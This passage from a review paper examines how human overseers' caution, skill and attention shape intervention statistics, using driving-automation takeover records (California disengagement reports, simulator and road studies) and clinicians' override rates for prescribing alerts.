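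People's beliefs about their job also affect how well they watch. Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, put 30 young men in a simulator and counted both hits and false alarms, which few takeover studies do. In one condition, the researchers told the men that the car handled everything. In the other, the men had to keep their hands on the wheel and monitor the system, and lost points for needless braking. The automation failed to deal with a real hazard in five of the 20 trials in each condition. Detection skill, d′, was 0.81 when the men had to monitor and 0.28 when they didn't, with no reliable change in their overall readiness to brake. With the threshold at the midpoint, a d′ of 0.81 corresponds to catching about 66% of faults and braking on 34% of harmless occasions. At 0.28, the figures are about 56% and 44%. Every participant did the monitoring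 condition last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

These findings all suggest that a person's hit rate falls when the system produces little for them to catch. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a visual search study that measured this directly. Wolfe and colleagues had people search displays for a target and varied how often one was present. When the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

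One explanation is that people raise their threshold when targets are rare, and signal detection theory shows why this can be sensible. Suppose an overseer wants to make as few mistakes as possible and considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. The best rule is to intervene only when the evidence is at least (1 − φ)/φ times as likely under a fault as under harmless behaviour. In the equal-curve model this puts the threshold at

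c = ln[(1 − φ)/φ] / d′

An overseer's c should be 0 when half of all occasions are faults, but about 1.5 when one in a hundred is a fault and the overseer has a d′ of 3. The higher c means requiring much stronger evidence before reporting a fault. The table shows the results for this overseer, whose skill stays the same throughout.

| Fault rate, φ | Share of faults missed | False-alarm rate, f |
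|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 51% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 79% | 0.007% |

On the road, a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm, which is a reason to keep the threshold low. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the best threshold at a fault rate of 1% is back at the midpoint.

The other explanation is that people's minds wander more when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people online. Each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. A T was present 10% of the time for 27 of them and half the time for the other 33. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most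 of the prevalence effect. For displays with a target, the best-fitting statistical model included mind wandering but not prevalence. This evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment that manipulated attention, because people reported their own mind wandering and may have been more willing to admit it after a search that felt careless. A prevalence of 10% is also far higher than the fault rate of a good driving system.

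The two explanations predict different patterns of errors in the logs. A higher threshold lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, while a wandering mind mainly reduces skill. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and the only one that worked was to interrupt the search with bursts of frequent targets and tell people how they had done. Detection rose but so did false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts had lowered the threshold. Both mechanisms are probably at work.

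Either way, the hit rate isn't a fixed property of the overseer. It depends on the fault rate, and so may the false-alarm rate, so the formula for the intervention rate becomes

r = φ·h(φ) + (1 − φ)·f(φ)

In the earlier example, System A produces 1,000 faults per million occasions, and the cautious overseer stops 97% of them and misses 30. Suppose engineers cut the faults tenfold, to 100 per million, but the overseer's hit rate drops to 70% because faults have become so rare. The overseer still misses 30 per million, so the improvement to the system doesn't reduce the number of faults that get through.

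A correction that uses the wrong hit rate gives the wrong fault rate. Suppose a company measures a hit rate of 93% in a test where half the occasions are faults, but the same people catch only 70% of faults in service. Even with no false alarms, dividing the intervention rate by 0.93 gives a fault rate about a quarter too low. A measured hit rate is useful only if it comes from conditions in which faults are about as rare as in service.

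### Caution and lasting differences between people

An experiment on caution has to let the person decide whether to intervene. In most takeover experiments, the car issues a request and the driver only has to respond. Ansar and Farooq studied both these takeovers, which they call mandatory, and those the driver chooses to make, which they call discretionary. Familiarity with automated vehicles lowered the mental workload of discretionary takeovers but made no significant difference to mandatory ones. They also note that the usual reaction-time measures matter less for discretionary takeovers, since there is no request to measure from.

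The same person can be more cautious when they have less time to decide. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, asked 315 people how much they would gain or lose from various outcomes, such as avoiding a collision or taking a shorter route. In two experiments with 54 people each, drivers then decided whether to follow a simulated car's suggestions. With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, they came close to making the choices with the greatest gain on the survey's scale. With less time, they tended to make simple, risk-averse choices, such as always avoiding a collision whatever the car suggested. A test route with many sudden events could therefore produce more needless takeovers than a calm one, even with the same driver and the same fault rate.

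People also differ in more lasting ways, such as memory and driving experience. Schnebelen and colleagues put 118 people through the same emergency in a driving simulator and analysed data from 113. Each had been reading a text on a side screen for several minutes when the car signalled them to take over. A stationary vehicle blocked the lane eight seconds ahead, and two faster cars were coming up in the next lane. People with better spatial working memory, better hand-eye coordination and a higher annual mileage were more likely to avoid a collision. Those better at suppressing impulses crashed more often, possibly because they had concentrated harder on the reading.

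The best statistical model predicted the outcome correctly for about 71% of people. Schnebelen and colleagues adapted the scenario from an earlier study in which 59% of drivers crashed, so predicting a crash for everyone in that study would have been right 59% of the time. They also tested each person in only one emergency, and one outcome isn't enough to distinguish a lasting ability from luck.

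Age and gender are easier to record than working memory, but studies disagree about their effects. Wu, Zhou and colleagues report that older drivers generally take longer to take over. Schnebelen and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which age explains only a small part of the variation. On gender, they cite studies in which men were slower, one in which women were slower, and one suggesting that the difference reverses with age. In the pedestrian experiment, women were more accurate than men, and gender explained 9.6% of the variance. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China*, a survey of 277 drivers, found that those under 20 were less inclined to take over than older drivers. Younger drivers may respond faster but be less willing to take over. An analyst adjusting a takeover log for differences between drivers can't assume that age and gender show how cautious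 each driver is.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature, in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. This range overstates how much people differ, because the studies also differed in their traffic, their warnings and what the drivers were doing beforehand. Even so, takeover times usually have a long upper tail, and a fair number of drivers need much longer than the average.

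### From the simulator to the road

Drivers can't get hurt in a simulator, which could change their behaviour in either direction. Real danger may make people watch more closely or take the wheel sooner. Britten and colleagues cite a comparison in which drivers responded faster to takeover requests in real traffic than in a simulator, and Liang and colleagues also warn that response times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Neither comparison shows whether people would intervene more often in real traffic.

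The participants also differ from working overseers. The students who watched the videos averaged 25 years old, and the men in the monitoring experiment averaged under 20 and had never used driver assistance. A company's safety drivers are trained and paid to watch. They may resemble one another more than volunteers do, or they may share a habit, such as taking over at the first doubt, that no volunteer sample would reveal. The size of the differences in these experiments is therefore weak evidence of how much the members of a professional team differ.

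Experimenters also need enough faults to measure anything in an hour or two. The car failed in 5 to 30% of the test videos in the student experiment and in a quarter of the trials in the monitoring experiment. A system fit for public roads fails far less often, so the prevalence effect suggests that hit rates would be lower there. With only five hazards per person, an individual's hit rate can also take only six values, from none to all five. That may be enough to compare group averages, but it gives only a rough idea of how much individuals differ.

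Takeover time, the most common measure in this research, is also a poor guide to how often people intervene. When a car requests a takeover, the log records one event whether the driver responds in one second or four. Takeover time may not be a good measure of safety either. Louw et al. (2017) found that how quickly drivers took over was largely independent of when and how well they avoided the hazard. Starting the avoiding manoeuvre too late predicted a collision, but a long takeover time didn't.

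## Intervention records from road tests and assisted driving

Road tests put trained people in charge of real cars and cover far more distance than simulator studies. California has the main public record of them. From 2014, the state required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report each year how far the cars drove and how often they disengaged from autonomous mode.

### A public score

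Journalists and campaigners used the reports to rank companies. Waymo's cars averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019 and Cruise's averaged 12,221, according to Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020). Companies reported these figures themselves and questioned their value, but the article points out that the American public had no other standardised measure of the technology.

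The campaign group Consumer Watchdog published earlier results by company. BMW had one disengagement in 638 miles, while Bosch had 1,442 in 981 miles, a rate more than 900 times as high. The gap in reliability may not have been that large, because one event in 638 miles is very little evidence of the true rate and the two companies may have been testing different things. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that tests of a new component are likely to produce a different rate from tests of a finished system.

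Critics quoted by Consumer Watchdog asked whether a crash would have followed if the driver had not intervened. Kyle Vogt, Cruise co-founder and chief technology officer, thought a crash often would not have followed. In Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he explained that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or out of caution in a situation the car could have handled. He also accused companies of choosing easy demonstration routes to keep their intervention counts low. Companies had an interest in discrediting an unflattering statistic, but Cruise had less reason than most to do so because it was near the top of the ranking.

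Waymo's position was less consistent. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) mentions a Waymo blog post announcing a rise from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement. But The Robot Report lists Waymo among the companies that called the reports misleading, and *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* attributes only a tiny fraction of disengagements to safety.

Company policy affected the disengagement count twice, first when drivers decided whether to take over and again when the company decided what to report. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) studied the 2022 and 2023 reports for the Department of Transportation in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*. They note that safety drivers were told to disengage if they had any doubts. Each company also defined a reportable disengagement in its own way. Waymo,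 for instance, left out takeovers where its simulations suggested that nothing bad would have happened.

One or two companies could dominate the state's totals. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of the 159,840 disengagements that companies reported between 2014 and 2018. The researchers who did that analysis discarded about 147,000 of them, or 92%, because the two companies that filed them had described every driver takeover only as "operator takeover". Apple filed about 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. The state's total fell by a fifth, from 8,216 to 6,562, only because Apple's count fell by nearly half. The other companies' combined count rose by about 50%.

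*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites research in which disengagements by the software became rarer over the years while takeovers by drivers remained common, and interprets this as a continuing lack of trust. Drivers who kept the same low threshold for taking over would produce this pattern. But drivers also notice mistakes that the software can't detect in itself, so the takeovers weren't necessarily needless. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator, and that anyone using it in a safety argument would have to assess how the drivers' ability to supervise has changed along with the software.

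### California's new measure

California has now dropped the measure. When the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) released the latest reports in February 2026, it warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". In April the department adopted new rules, which take effect in stages. Its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026), lists system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the new safety metrics.

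The California DMV dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. A company now has to report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure. The department wants data that reflect "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices". It thus accepts that overseers' caution affected the old figures.

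The old count corresponds to φh + (1 − φ)f, the needed takeovers plus the needless ones. If the new rule works as intended, only φh remains. For the earlier example of a system that commits 1,000 faults in a million occasions, the old rule would give 4,966 takeovers under the cautious overseer and 800 under the relaxed one, a sixfold difference. The new rule would give 970 and 600. The floor also disappears, so a company that halves its faults will halve its count, provided its drivers catch the same share as before.

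But the new measure still leaves out faults that the driver doesn't notice. In the same example, the system looks 38% better under the relaxed overseer, who misses far more of its faults. A company can improve its figure by employing less observant drivers.

Some of the other new metrics could capture part of what drivers miss. Police officers can issue a notice when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law, and companies must report crashes and hard braking. The February announcement defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A car that drifts briefly into an empty lane would probably trigger none of these. The hard-braking definition also doesn't require the software to have applied the brakes, so braking by a startled safety driver might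 be counted too.

It is also unclear what companies will treat as a system failure. The old rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, already limited disengagements to detected failures and cases where safe operation required the driver to take over. Read strictly, it excluded a nervous driver's needless takeover, but the department now describes it as having covered any deactivation, including precautionary ones. Companies' interpretations of the new wording may differ just as much.

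The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving, including cases where its performance is "degraded or inhibited". It's unclear whether this covers software that works as designed but makes a poor decision. Khan and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,500 disengagement reports from 2021 in which 69% of the causes were limitations of this general kind, such as missing an object or predicting its path wrongly, and 14% were clear software or hardware breakdowns. A company that counted only breakdowns could leave out most of the necessary takeovers.

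### Reviewing each takeover in Munich

To find out which takeovers were needless, someone has to examine what the car was doing before each one. Seegert and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, did this for the van whose 30 takeovers in 236 km illustrated the floor under the rate. They made 26 trips on a fixed suburban route over four days in September 2025. An expert then went through the recordings of what the van had sensed and planned, and sorted the takeovers into five categories:

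- The driver prevented a probable accident.
- The van was misbehaving but would probably have recovered without help.
- The van was about to break a traffic rule.
- The van had stopped safely but couldn't continue.
- The van was operating safely and legally, so the takeover was unnecessary.

The last category contains the six needless takeovers, 20% of the total, that Seegert and colleagues attribute to over-cautious driving. Without them, the rate falls from 0.127 to 0.102 per kilometre, so caution raised the measured rate by a quarter.

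This estimate is rough. With 30 events, the 95% confidence interval for the needless share runs from about 8% to 39%, even if we treat the takeovers as independent. A remote operator initiated five of the takeovers to free the stuck van, and without those the needless share is six in 25, or 24%. The share would also be higher if it included cases where the van was misbehaving but would probably have recovered. A single reviewer made all these judgments from the recordings, without hearing from the safety driver, who may have noticed something the sensors did not capture. Because the review covered only takeovers, it could not find faults that the driver had let pass.

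The van's real errors make the needless takeovers seem more reasonable. Most of these takeovers happened as the van approached an object it had detected, but in eight other cases the van lost track of such an object. In one of those cases, it began to accelerate towards a bus directly ahead. A driver may not be able to tell the two situations apart until there is little time left to brake, so a low threshold for taking over made sense in this van. Seegert and colleagues blame the needless takeovers on a lack of trust and on poor feedback about the system's confidence. If they are right, a better display could lower the takeover rate without any change to the driving software.

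The Munich results also show how much California's new definition leaves open. Three takeovers followed hardware failures and one followed a positioning failure, all plainly malfunctions. Another 12 followed perception errors, and eight followed limitations of the planning software, such as its inability to get round parked cars. The rate is one reportable takeover every 59 km if only those first four count, but one every 9.8 km if all 24 do.

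### What Tesla users give as reasons

Interviews can provide drivers' own reasons for disengaging the automation. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, asked 103 Tesla users why they switched off Autopilot, the standard driver assistance, or FSD Beta, a test version of software that also handles city streets. Drivers must constantly supervise both systems.

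Many of the reasons users gave were faults, such as the car steering towards traffic in the next lane, running a red light or braking hard for no visible reason. Other reasons had little to do with safety. People took over because they were in a hurry, because they enjoyed driving, because a passenger felt uncomfortable, or because the car's behaviour embarrassed them in front of other road users.

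Some users took over before the car started a manoeuvre because they did not trust it to finish safely. Nordhoff and De Winter note that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary. One user admitted that the car would probably have made the turn, while another disengaged FSD Beta "all the time" and attributed this to their own way of driving.

Drivers also decide when to use the system, which affects the mileage in the denominator of the takeover rate. Some users left FSD Beta off when they were tired, since supervising it demanded too much attention. Others avoided it on unfamiliar roads. One driver tested each software update on the same roads and, if it performed badly several times on one stretch, stopped using it there until the next update. That driver's takeovers per mile would fall soon after each update, without any further change to the software, because the most difficult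 miles would drop out of the record.

A cautious driver who uses the system only where it works well may record fewer takeovers per mile than a bolder driver who uses it everywhere, even though caution usually leads to more takeovers. Professional test drivers have less freedom to choose where they use the system, though their employers can select the routes.

The interviews don't show how common each reason is. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited participants through Tesla forums and social media, and 91% of them were men. These participants were probably more interested in the technology than the average owner.

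### Learning by the driver or trust by the overseer

When interventions fall over time, the system may have improved or its overseers may have come to trust it more. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied a setting where improvement is expected, because the "system" is a person learning a job. Trainees at the company Vay drove cars through Las Vegas by video link from a control station, with a safety driver in the car who could take over. Between August 2023 and December 2024, 25 trainees drove 14,292 km, and Hans and Adamy counted 183 interventions.

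Interventions per 100 km fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 km and then levelled off, which Hans and Adamy interpret as a learning curve. But they don't model who was supervising, and a safety driver who has watched a trainee handle dozens of junctions may wait a little longer before intervening at the next one.

When a safety driver waits longer before intervening, the record can show fewer interventions. Trainees with less than 200 km of experience braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light 27 times. In 25 of these cases, the trainee had called out the sign or light but did not brake adequately. A more trusting safety driver might have waited another moment, and the car might have stopped in time without an intervention.

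Trust is unlikely to explain the whole fall, though. The most common problem was a failure to react in time to other road users or obstacles. It led to 49 interventions in the 4,133 km that trainees drove with less than 200 km of experience, but only five in the 4,665 km that they drove with 500 to 800 km of experience, an elevenfold drop per kilometre. If the trainees had not improved at all and the safety drivers had caught 97% of these errors at first, the safety drivers would have to have caught only about 9% by the end, which is hard to believe in city traffic. If they had instead gone from catching 97% to catching 70%, trust would account for a 1.4-fold drop, and the trainees would still have made only about one-eighth as many errors per kilometre as at first.

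Part of the drop may also come from a change in who was driving. All 25 trainees contributed to the first 200 km, but only 16 to the last stage. If weaker trainees left or progressed more slowly, the average would have improved even without any learning.

Like its companion paper, *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), the study includes only interventions where the safety driver acted appropriately, for example after a trainee's error. This should remove most false alarms, much as California's new rule is meant to, but it leaves out errors that the safety driver missed or tolerated. Hans and Adamy acknowledge that they can't tell whether the recorded errors would have led to danger. The company could test the effect of trust by sometimes assigning a safety driver who doesn't know how experienced the trainee is.

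### The missing rates for individual drivers

The most direct evidence of differences between overseers would be the takeover rate of each safety driver testing the same software on the same roads. No published study appears to report these rates. California's reports identify the company, the vehicle and whether the car or the driver ended autonomous mode, but not the individual driver. The Munich study doesn't separate its results by safety driver, and the remote-driving study groups them by the trainee's experience.

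Wang and Zhou's ADAS-TO dataset comes closest because it identifies the driver in each of its 16,446 takeovers, which involve 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. The recordings come from the Tampa area and from volunteers elsewhere. All the cars ran software based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. The software either controlled the car or recorded what the manufacturer's own system did.

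In 60% of the takeovers, the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop, for example at a red light or stop sign, rather than responding to a problem. Wang and Zhou removed these planned manoeuvres and the unclear cases, which left 6,206 takeovers, or 38%. An unfiltered count for one of these drivers would therefore depend heavily on how many junctions were on their route.

The filtering also relies on human judgment. When members of the research team labelled 325 of the clips again without seeing the first label, the two labels matched in 79% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53.

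A few people account for many of the takeovers. Wang and Zhou examined 308 takeovers by 182 drivers that happened while the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead. Five drivers accounted for 75 of them, or about a quarter. Those five weren't necessarily unusually nervous, as they may have driven more. ADAS-TO can't provide a takeover rate for each driver because it consists of 20-second clips centred on takeovers and doesn't include the total distance each person drove with the system on.

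The same analysis shows that takeovers depend partly on the car's behaviour. Wang and Zhou modelled how people brake after taking over, and used the model to predict how a human driver would have approached the vehicle ahead. They compared this prediction with the car's actual approach, measured as the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. The odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher for every 0.01 per second by which the car's value exceeded the prediction. The result held when the five most prolific drivers were excluded. People are more likely to take over when the car closes in faster than a human driver would, but the data can't show whether the car would have braked in time.

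Wang and Zhou extracted their clips from logs of whole drives, so researchers could probably recover the missing distances and then calculate a takeover rate for each driver. But the dataset covers 99 car models, and its drivers used different roads, so a difference between two drivers' rates could still come from the car or the route.

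## Records of clinicians accepting or overriding alerts

Prescribing software usually records which clinician received each alert, so researchers can compare hundreds of overseers who use the same software, which the public records of road tests don't allow.

### How an alert becomes a statistic

When a clinician enters an order, the software checks it against information such as the patient's age, allergies, kidney function and other drugs, and displays an alert if it finds a possible problem. Changing or canceling the order counts as accepting the alert, and going ahead anyway counts as overriding it. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026), the most common form of alert is a pop-up that blocks the screen until the clinician responds. Other systems show a line of text beside the order, in which case an override means only that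 the clinician left the order unchanged.

Hospitals treat the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians override, as a measure of alert quality. Clinicians know the patient, so if they dismiss nine in ten alerts of some kind, those alerts are presumably mostly noise. In the terms used for safety drivers, the alert program is the system, an alert that doesn't apply to the patient is a fault, and an override is an intervention. The override rate is therefore φh + (1 − φ)f, the same formula as for the takeover rate.

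Most of the systems discussed here compare an order with fixed rules, often supplied by a database company. The exceptions, which use machine learning, are MedGuard, a Taiwanese program that flags drugs without a matching diagnosis, and several alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### Override rates and appropriate overrides

The 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* report override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%, and their reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Studies with similar override rates can differ widely in how many of the overrides were appropriate. In two of the intensive-care studies, clinicians overrode about 87% and 92% of drug-interaction alerts, but reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate in the first study and 82% appropriate in the second. A hospital looking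 only at the override rates would have thought the two sets of alerts about equally bad.

The appropriateness figure has a different weakness, because it covers only the alerts that clinicians overrode. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians overrode about 60% of alerts and reviewers judged 32% of those overrides inappropriate, so about 19% of all alerts were relevant but overridden. The total share of relevant alerts could be anywhere from about 19%, if clinicians were wrong to accept every remaining alert, to about 59%, if they were right every time.

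Even this range depends on treating every appropriate override as a sign that the alert was irrelevant. "Will monitor as recommended" is one of the most common reasons for overriding an interaction alert, and reviewers usually judge it appropriate, although a doctor who does monitor the patient has followed the alert's advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, and in 650 of those overrides (88%) they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The log counts all 650 as overrides and doesn't show whether the users did what they said.

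Some alerts also reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists an emergency-department alert that fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. Overriding it was sensible whether or not the rule behind it was sound.

Logged acceptances can be just as misleading. Park and colleagues reviewed 382 alerts, and doctors' responses to them, from the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. The log classed 200 as overridden and 182 as not overridden. Reviewers judged 7% of the first group and 7.7% of the second to be relevant, so the logged responses did not help distinguish good alerts from bad ones. One reason was that many doctors dropped the order when the alert appeared, then entered the same prescription again within 48 hours. Counting these cases as overrides raised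 the total to 355, which means at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were also overrides.

| | Doctor overrode the alert | Doctor followed the alert | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert irrelevant (354)** | 340 | 8 | 6 |
| **Alert relevant (28)** | 15 | 13 | 0 |

With the responses corrected in this way, the doctors show some skill at telling good alerts from bad. They overrode 96% of the irrelevant alerts (h) and 54% of the relevant ones (f), which gives a d′ of about 1.7. But they overrode alerts so readily that they lost more than half of the useful warnings. The override rate of 92.9% hardly reflects this loss, since it would still have been 89% if the doctors had followed every relevant alert.

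Only 28 alerts were relevant, so the 54% is a rough figure. Park and colleagues also chose alerts that doctors often overrode, so irrelevant alerts probably made up a larger share of their sample than of the hospital's alerts in general. The reviewers agreed only moderately about relevance (a kappa of 0.47) and less about whether the doctor had responded well (0.28). Reported agreement was much higher in the studies in the systematic review, from 0.79 to 0.97.

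A high override rate can come from good judgment. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) cites an independent test of a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic, in which 12% of alerts were correct. A clinician with perfect judgment would have overridden the other 88%. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, which would not appear in an override log because they triggered no alert.

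### How widely clinicians differ

A log of 157,482 responses to outpatient prescribing warnings, from 1,717 clinicians, gives a direct estimate of the variance between overseers. The average override rate was 45.2%, and the estimated range for 95% of clinicians was 13.7% to 76.7%. Despite this wide range, differences between clinicians accounted for only 11% of the variability in overriding, because a single decision to override depends mostly on the patient, the drug and the particular warning.

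The 11% is an intraclass correlation (ρ). With about 92 responses per clinician, the design effect is about 11, so the log estimates the average override rate roughly as precisely as 14,000 independent responses would. Clinicians' override rates have an implied standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, or a coefficient of variation of 0.36. That is less than half of the 0.8 assumed earlier for safety drivers, though override rates have less room to vary because they can't exceed 100%.

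Clinicians differed most in how they responded to recommendations based on the patient's age or kidney function, where differences between clinicians accounted for 25.4% and 24.2% of the variability, respectively. Earlier reviews had found that overrides of these two kinds were the most likely to be inappropriate. Of the 92 clinicians who received at least ten kidney recommendations, 36 overrode at least 90% of them, including nine who overrode every one.

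None of these figures shows how much of the difference comes from the clinicians themselves, since they also treated different patients. In *The Effect of Provider Characteristics on the Responses to Medication-Related Decision Support*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2015) looked for characteristics that predict overriding among 422 Boston-area primary care physicians who all used the same set of rules. Six characteristics together explained 30% of the variance between physicians in one version of the override rate and 50% in another. These included age, seniority and the ranking of the physician's medical school, but also the number of patients per day and whether the physician accepted Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, so part of the explained variance reflected differences in workload and patients.

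The result also depended on the denominator. Staff physicians overrode 49% of their alerts and doctors in training 45%, but doctors in training overrode about 1.8 times as many alerts per prescription. A hospital looking for its heaviest overriders would identify a different group depending on which rate it used.

### Role, specialty and case mix

In a Seoul emergency department, residents, who are still training in their specialty, overrode 64% of their medication alerts, and faculty overrode 56%. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports these rates from an analysis of 102,887 alerts to 611 doctors in the same department that Park and colleagues later studied. The gap might come from differences in the patients, drugs and alerts that each group deals with (*case mix*). Case mix matters in this department, where doctors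 overrode 86% of alerts for patients with cuts and 49% for those with nausea or vomiting.

Yoo and colleagues adjusted for the doctor's specialty, the severity of the patient's condition, the main complaint, and the type of alert and drug. The odds ratio for overriding alerts, comparing faculty with residents, only changed from 0.71 to 0.73, so measured case mix explains almost none of that gap. It does explain the gap between internists and emergency doctors. Internists' odds of overriding were 13% lower than emergency doctors' before adjustment and 3% higher after it, and the remaining 3% difference is small enough to be chance.

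The faculty figure comes from only 1,691 alerts, and the published confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.81 treats them as independent. If ρ were also 0.11 here, the interval would run from roughly 0.61 to 0.87. The gap would remain, but it might partly reflect how doctors work with the software, because the study relied on logs and could have missed prescriptions that doctors cancelled and re-entered.

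The person who sees an alert may not be the one who made the decision. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched prescribers on three cardiac wards in London. On ward rounds, senior doctors generally decided on the treatment while a junior colleague typed the order and dealt with the alert. Prescribers overrode 80% of 56 alerts on ward rounds and 51% of 63 at other times. Two nurse prescribers overrode none, but the difference between them and the doctors was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for ward rounds. A junior doctor's high override rate may therefore reflect a senior doctor's decisions and a hurried round.

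Specialists can also have good reason to dismiss an alert that other doctors need. In interviews for *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, a doctor said that anaesthetists constantly prescribe certain anti-nausea drugs together, while other doctors rarely do and might need the reminder.

The gap between departments was much larger for a genetic alert. Some variants of the gene CYP2C9 slow the breakdown of ibuprofen and similar painkillers, which raises the risk of side effects. Massmann, Petry and colleagues examined 2,361 alerts about these variants at Sanford Health, an American health system, in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025). Emergency clinicians overrode three of 75 alerts (4%), while those in family and internal medicine overrode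 523 of 1,008 (52%).

Patients' prescription histories could in principle produce this whole gap, but they do not fully explain the higher override rate in primary care. Across all departments, clinicians overrode 4% of alerts for patients who had never been prescribed one of these painkillers and 60% for those who had. Clinicians who all responded to alerts in the same way would therefore produce the two departments' rates if none of the emergency patients and about 86% of the primary-care patients had an earlier prescription. After adjustment for earlier prescriptions, however, the odds of an override were still 2.72 times as high in primary care as in all other departments combined, compared with about 3 times in the raw counts. The adjusted model gives no separate figure for emergency care, where the low rate may still be mostly due to which patients the department sees.

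The alert's design may also have contributed. It removed the painkiller from the order by default, so a clinician who clicked through without reading would have accepted the alert. Clicking through most drug alerts without reading overrides them.

MedGuard's acceptance rates vary even more by specialty. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, studied its first year at a Taiwanese hospital, where doctors accepted 56.55% of its alerts. The rate was 96.59% in ophthalmology and zero in rheumatology. But only 44 doctors used the program, across 23 specialties, so a specialty's rate may mostly reflect the habits of one or two people. Doctors could also accept an alert just by adding the suggested diagnosis to the record, so acceptance is weak evidence that the program caught a bad prescription. Staff of MedGuard's maker, AESOP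 Technology, took part in the study.

The patient's race and sex might also affect how clinicians respond. Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, analysed 2.85 million alerts to 512 primary-care clinicians in New York. In a simple model, the odds that a clinician would act on an alert were about 2% lower for Black patients than for white patients, and higher for Asian and Hispanic patients. No difference by race remained statistically significant once the model accounted for which alert had fired and which clinician had received it. The mix of alerts differed between groups, and Black and Hispanic patients, for example, were much less likely than white patients to trigger alerts about medication. The loss of significance may be partly a statistical effect, because a 2% difference easily passes a significance test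 that treats 2.85 million alerts as independent. A small gap by sex remained in a further analysis, with the odds of action about 6% lower for women.

### Alert fatigue and change over time

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to dismiss alerts, including important ones, because there are so many. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for it among 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The explanations were overload, in which people have too much information to sort through, and desensitisation, in which they stop responding to an alert they have seen many times.

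The results supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder about recommended care, such as a vaccine or a cancer screening, for each additional reminder per visit. If the effect is causal, someone who accepts 20% of reminders would accept fewer than 10% after the clinic added two more per visit. An alert's override rate would then depend on how many other alerts the clinician receives during the visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones for the same patient. The clinician's number of visits per year, sex, profession and participation in a federal incentive programme made no difference.

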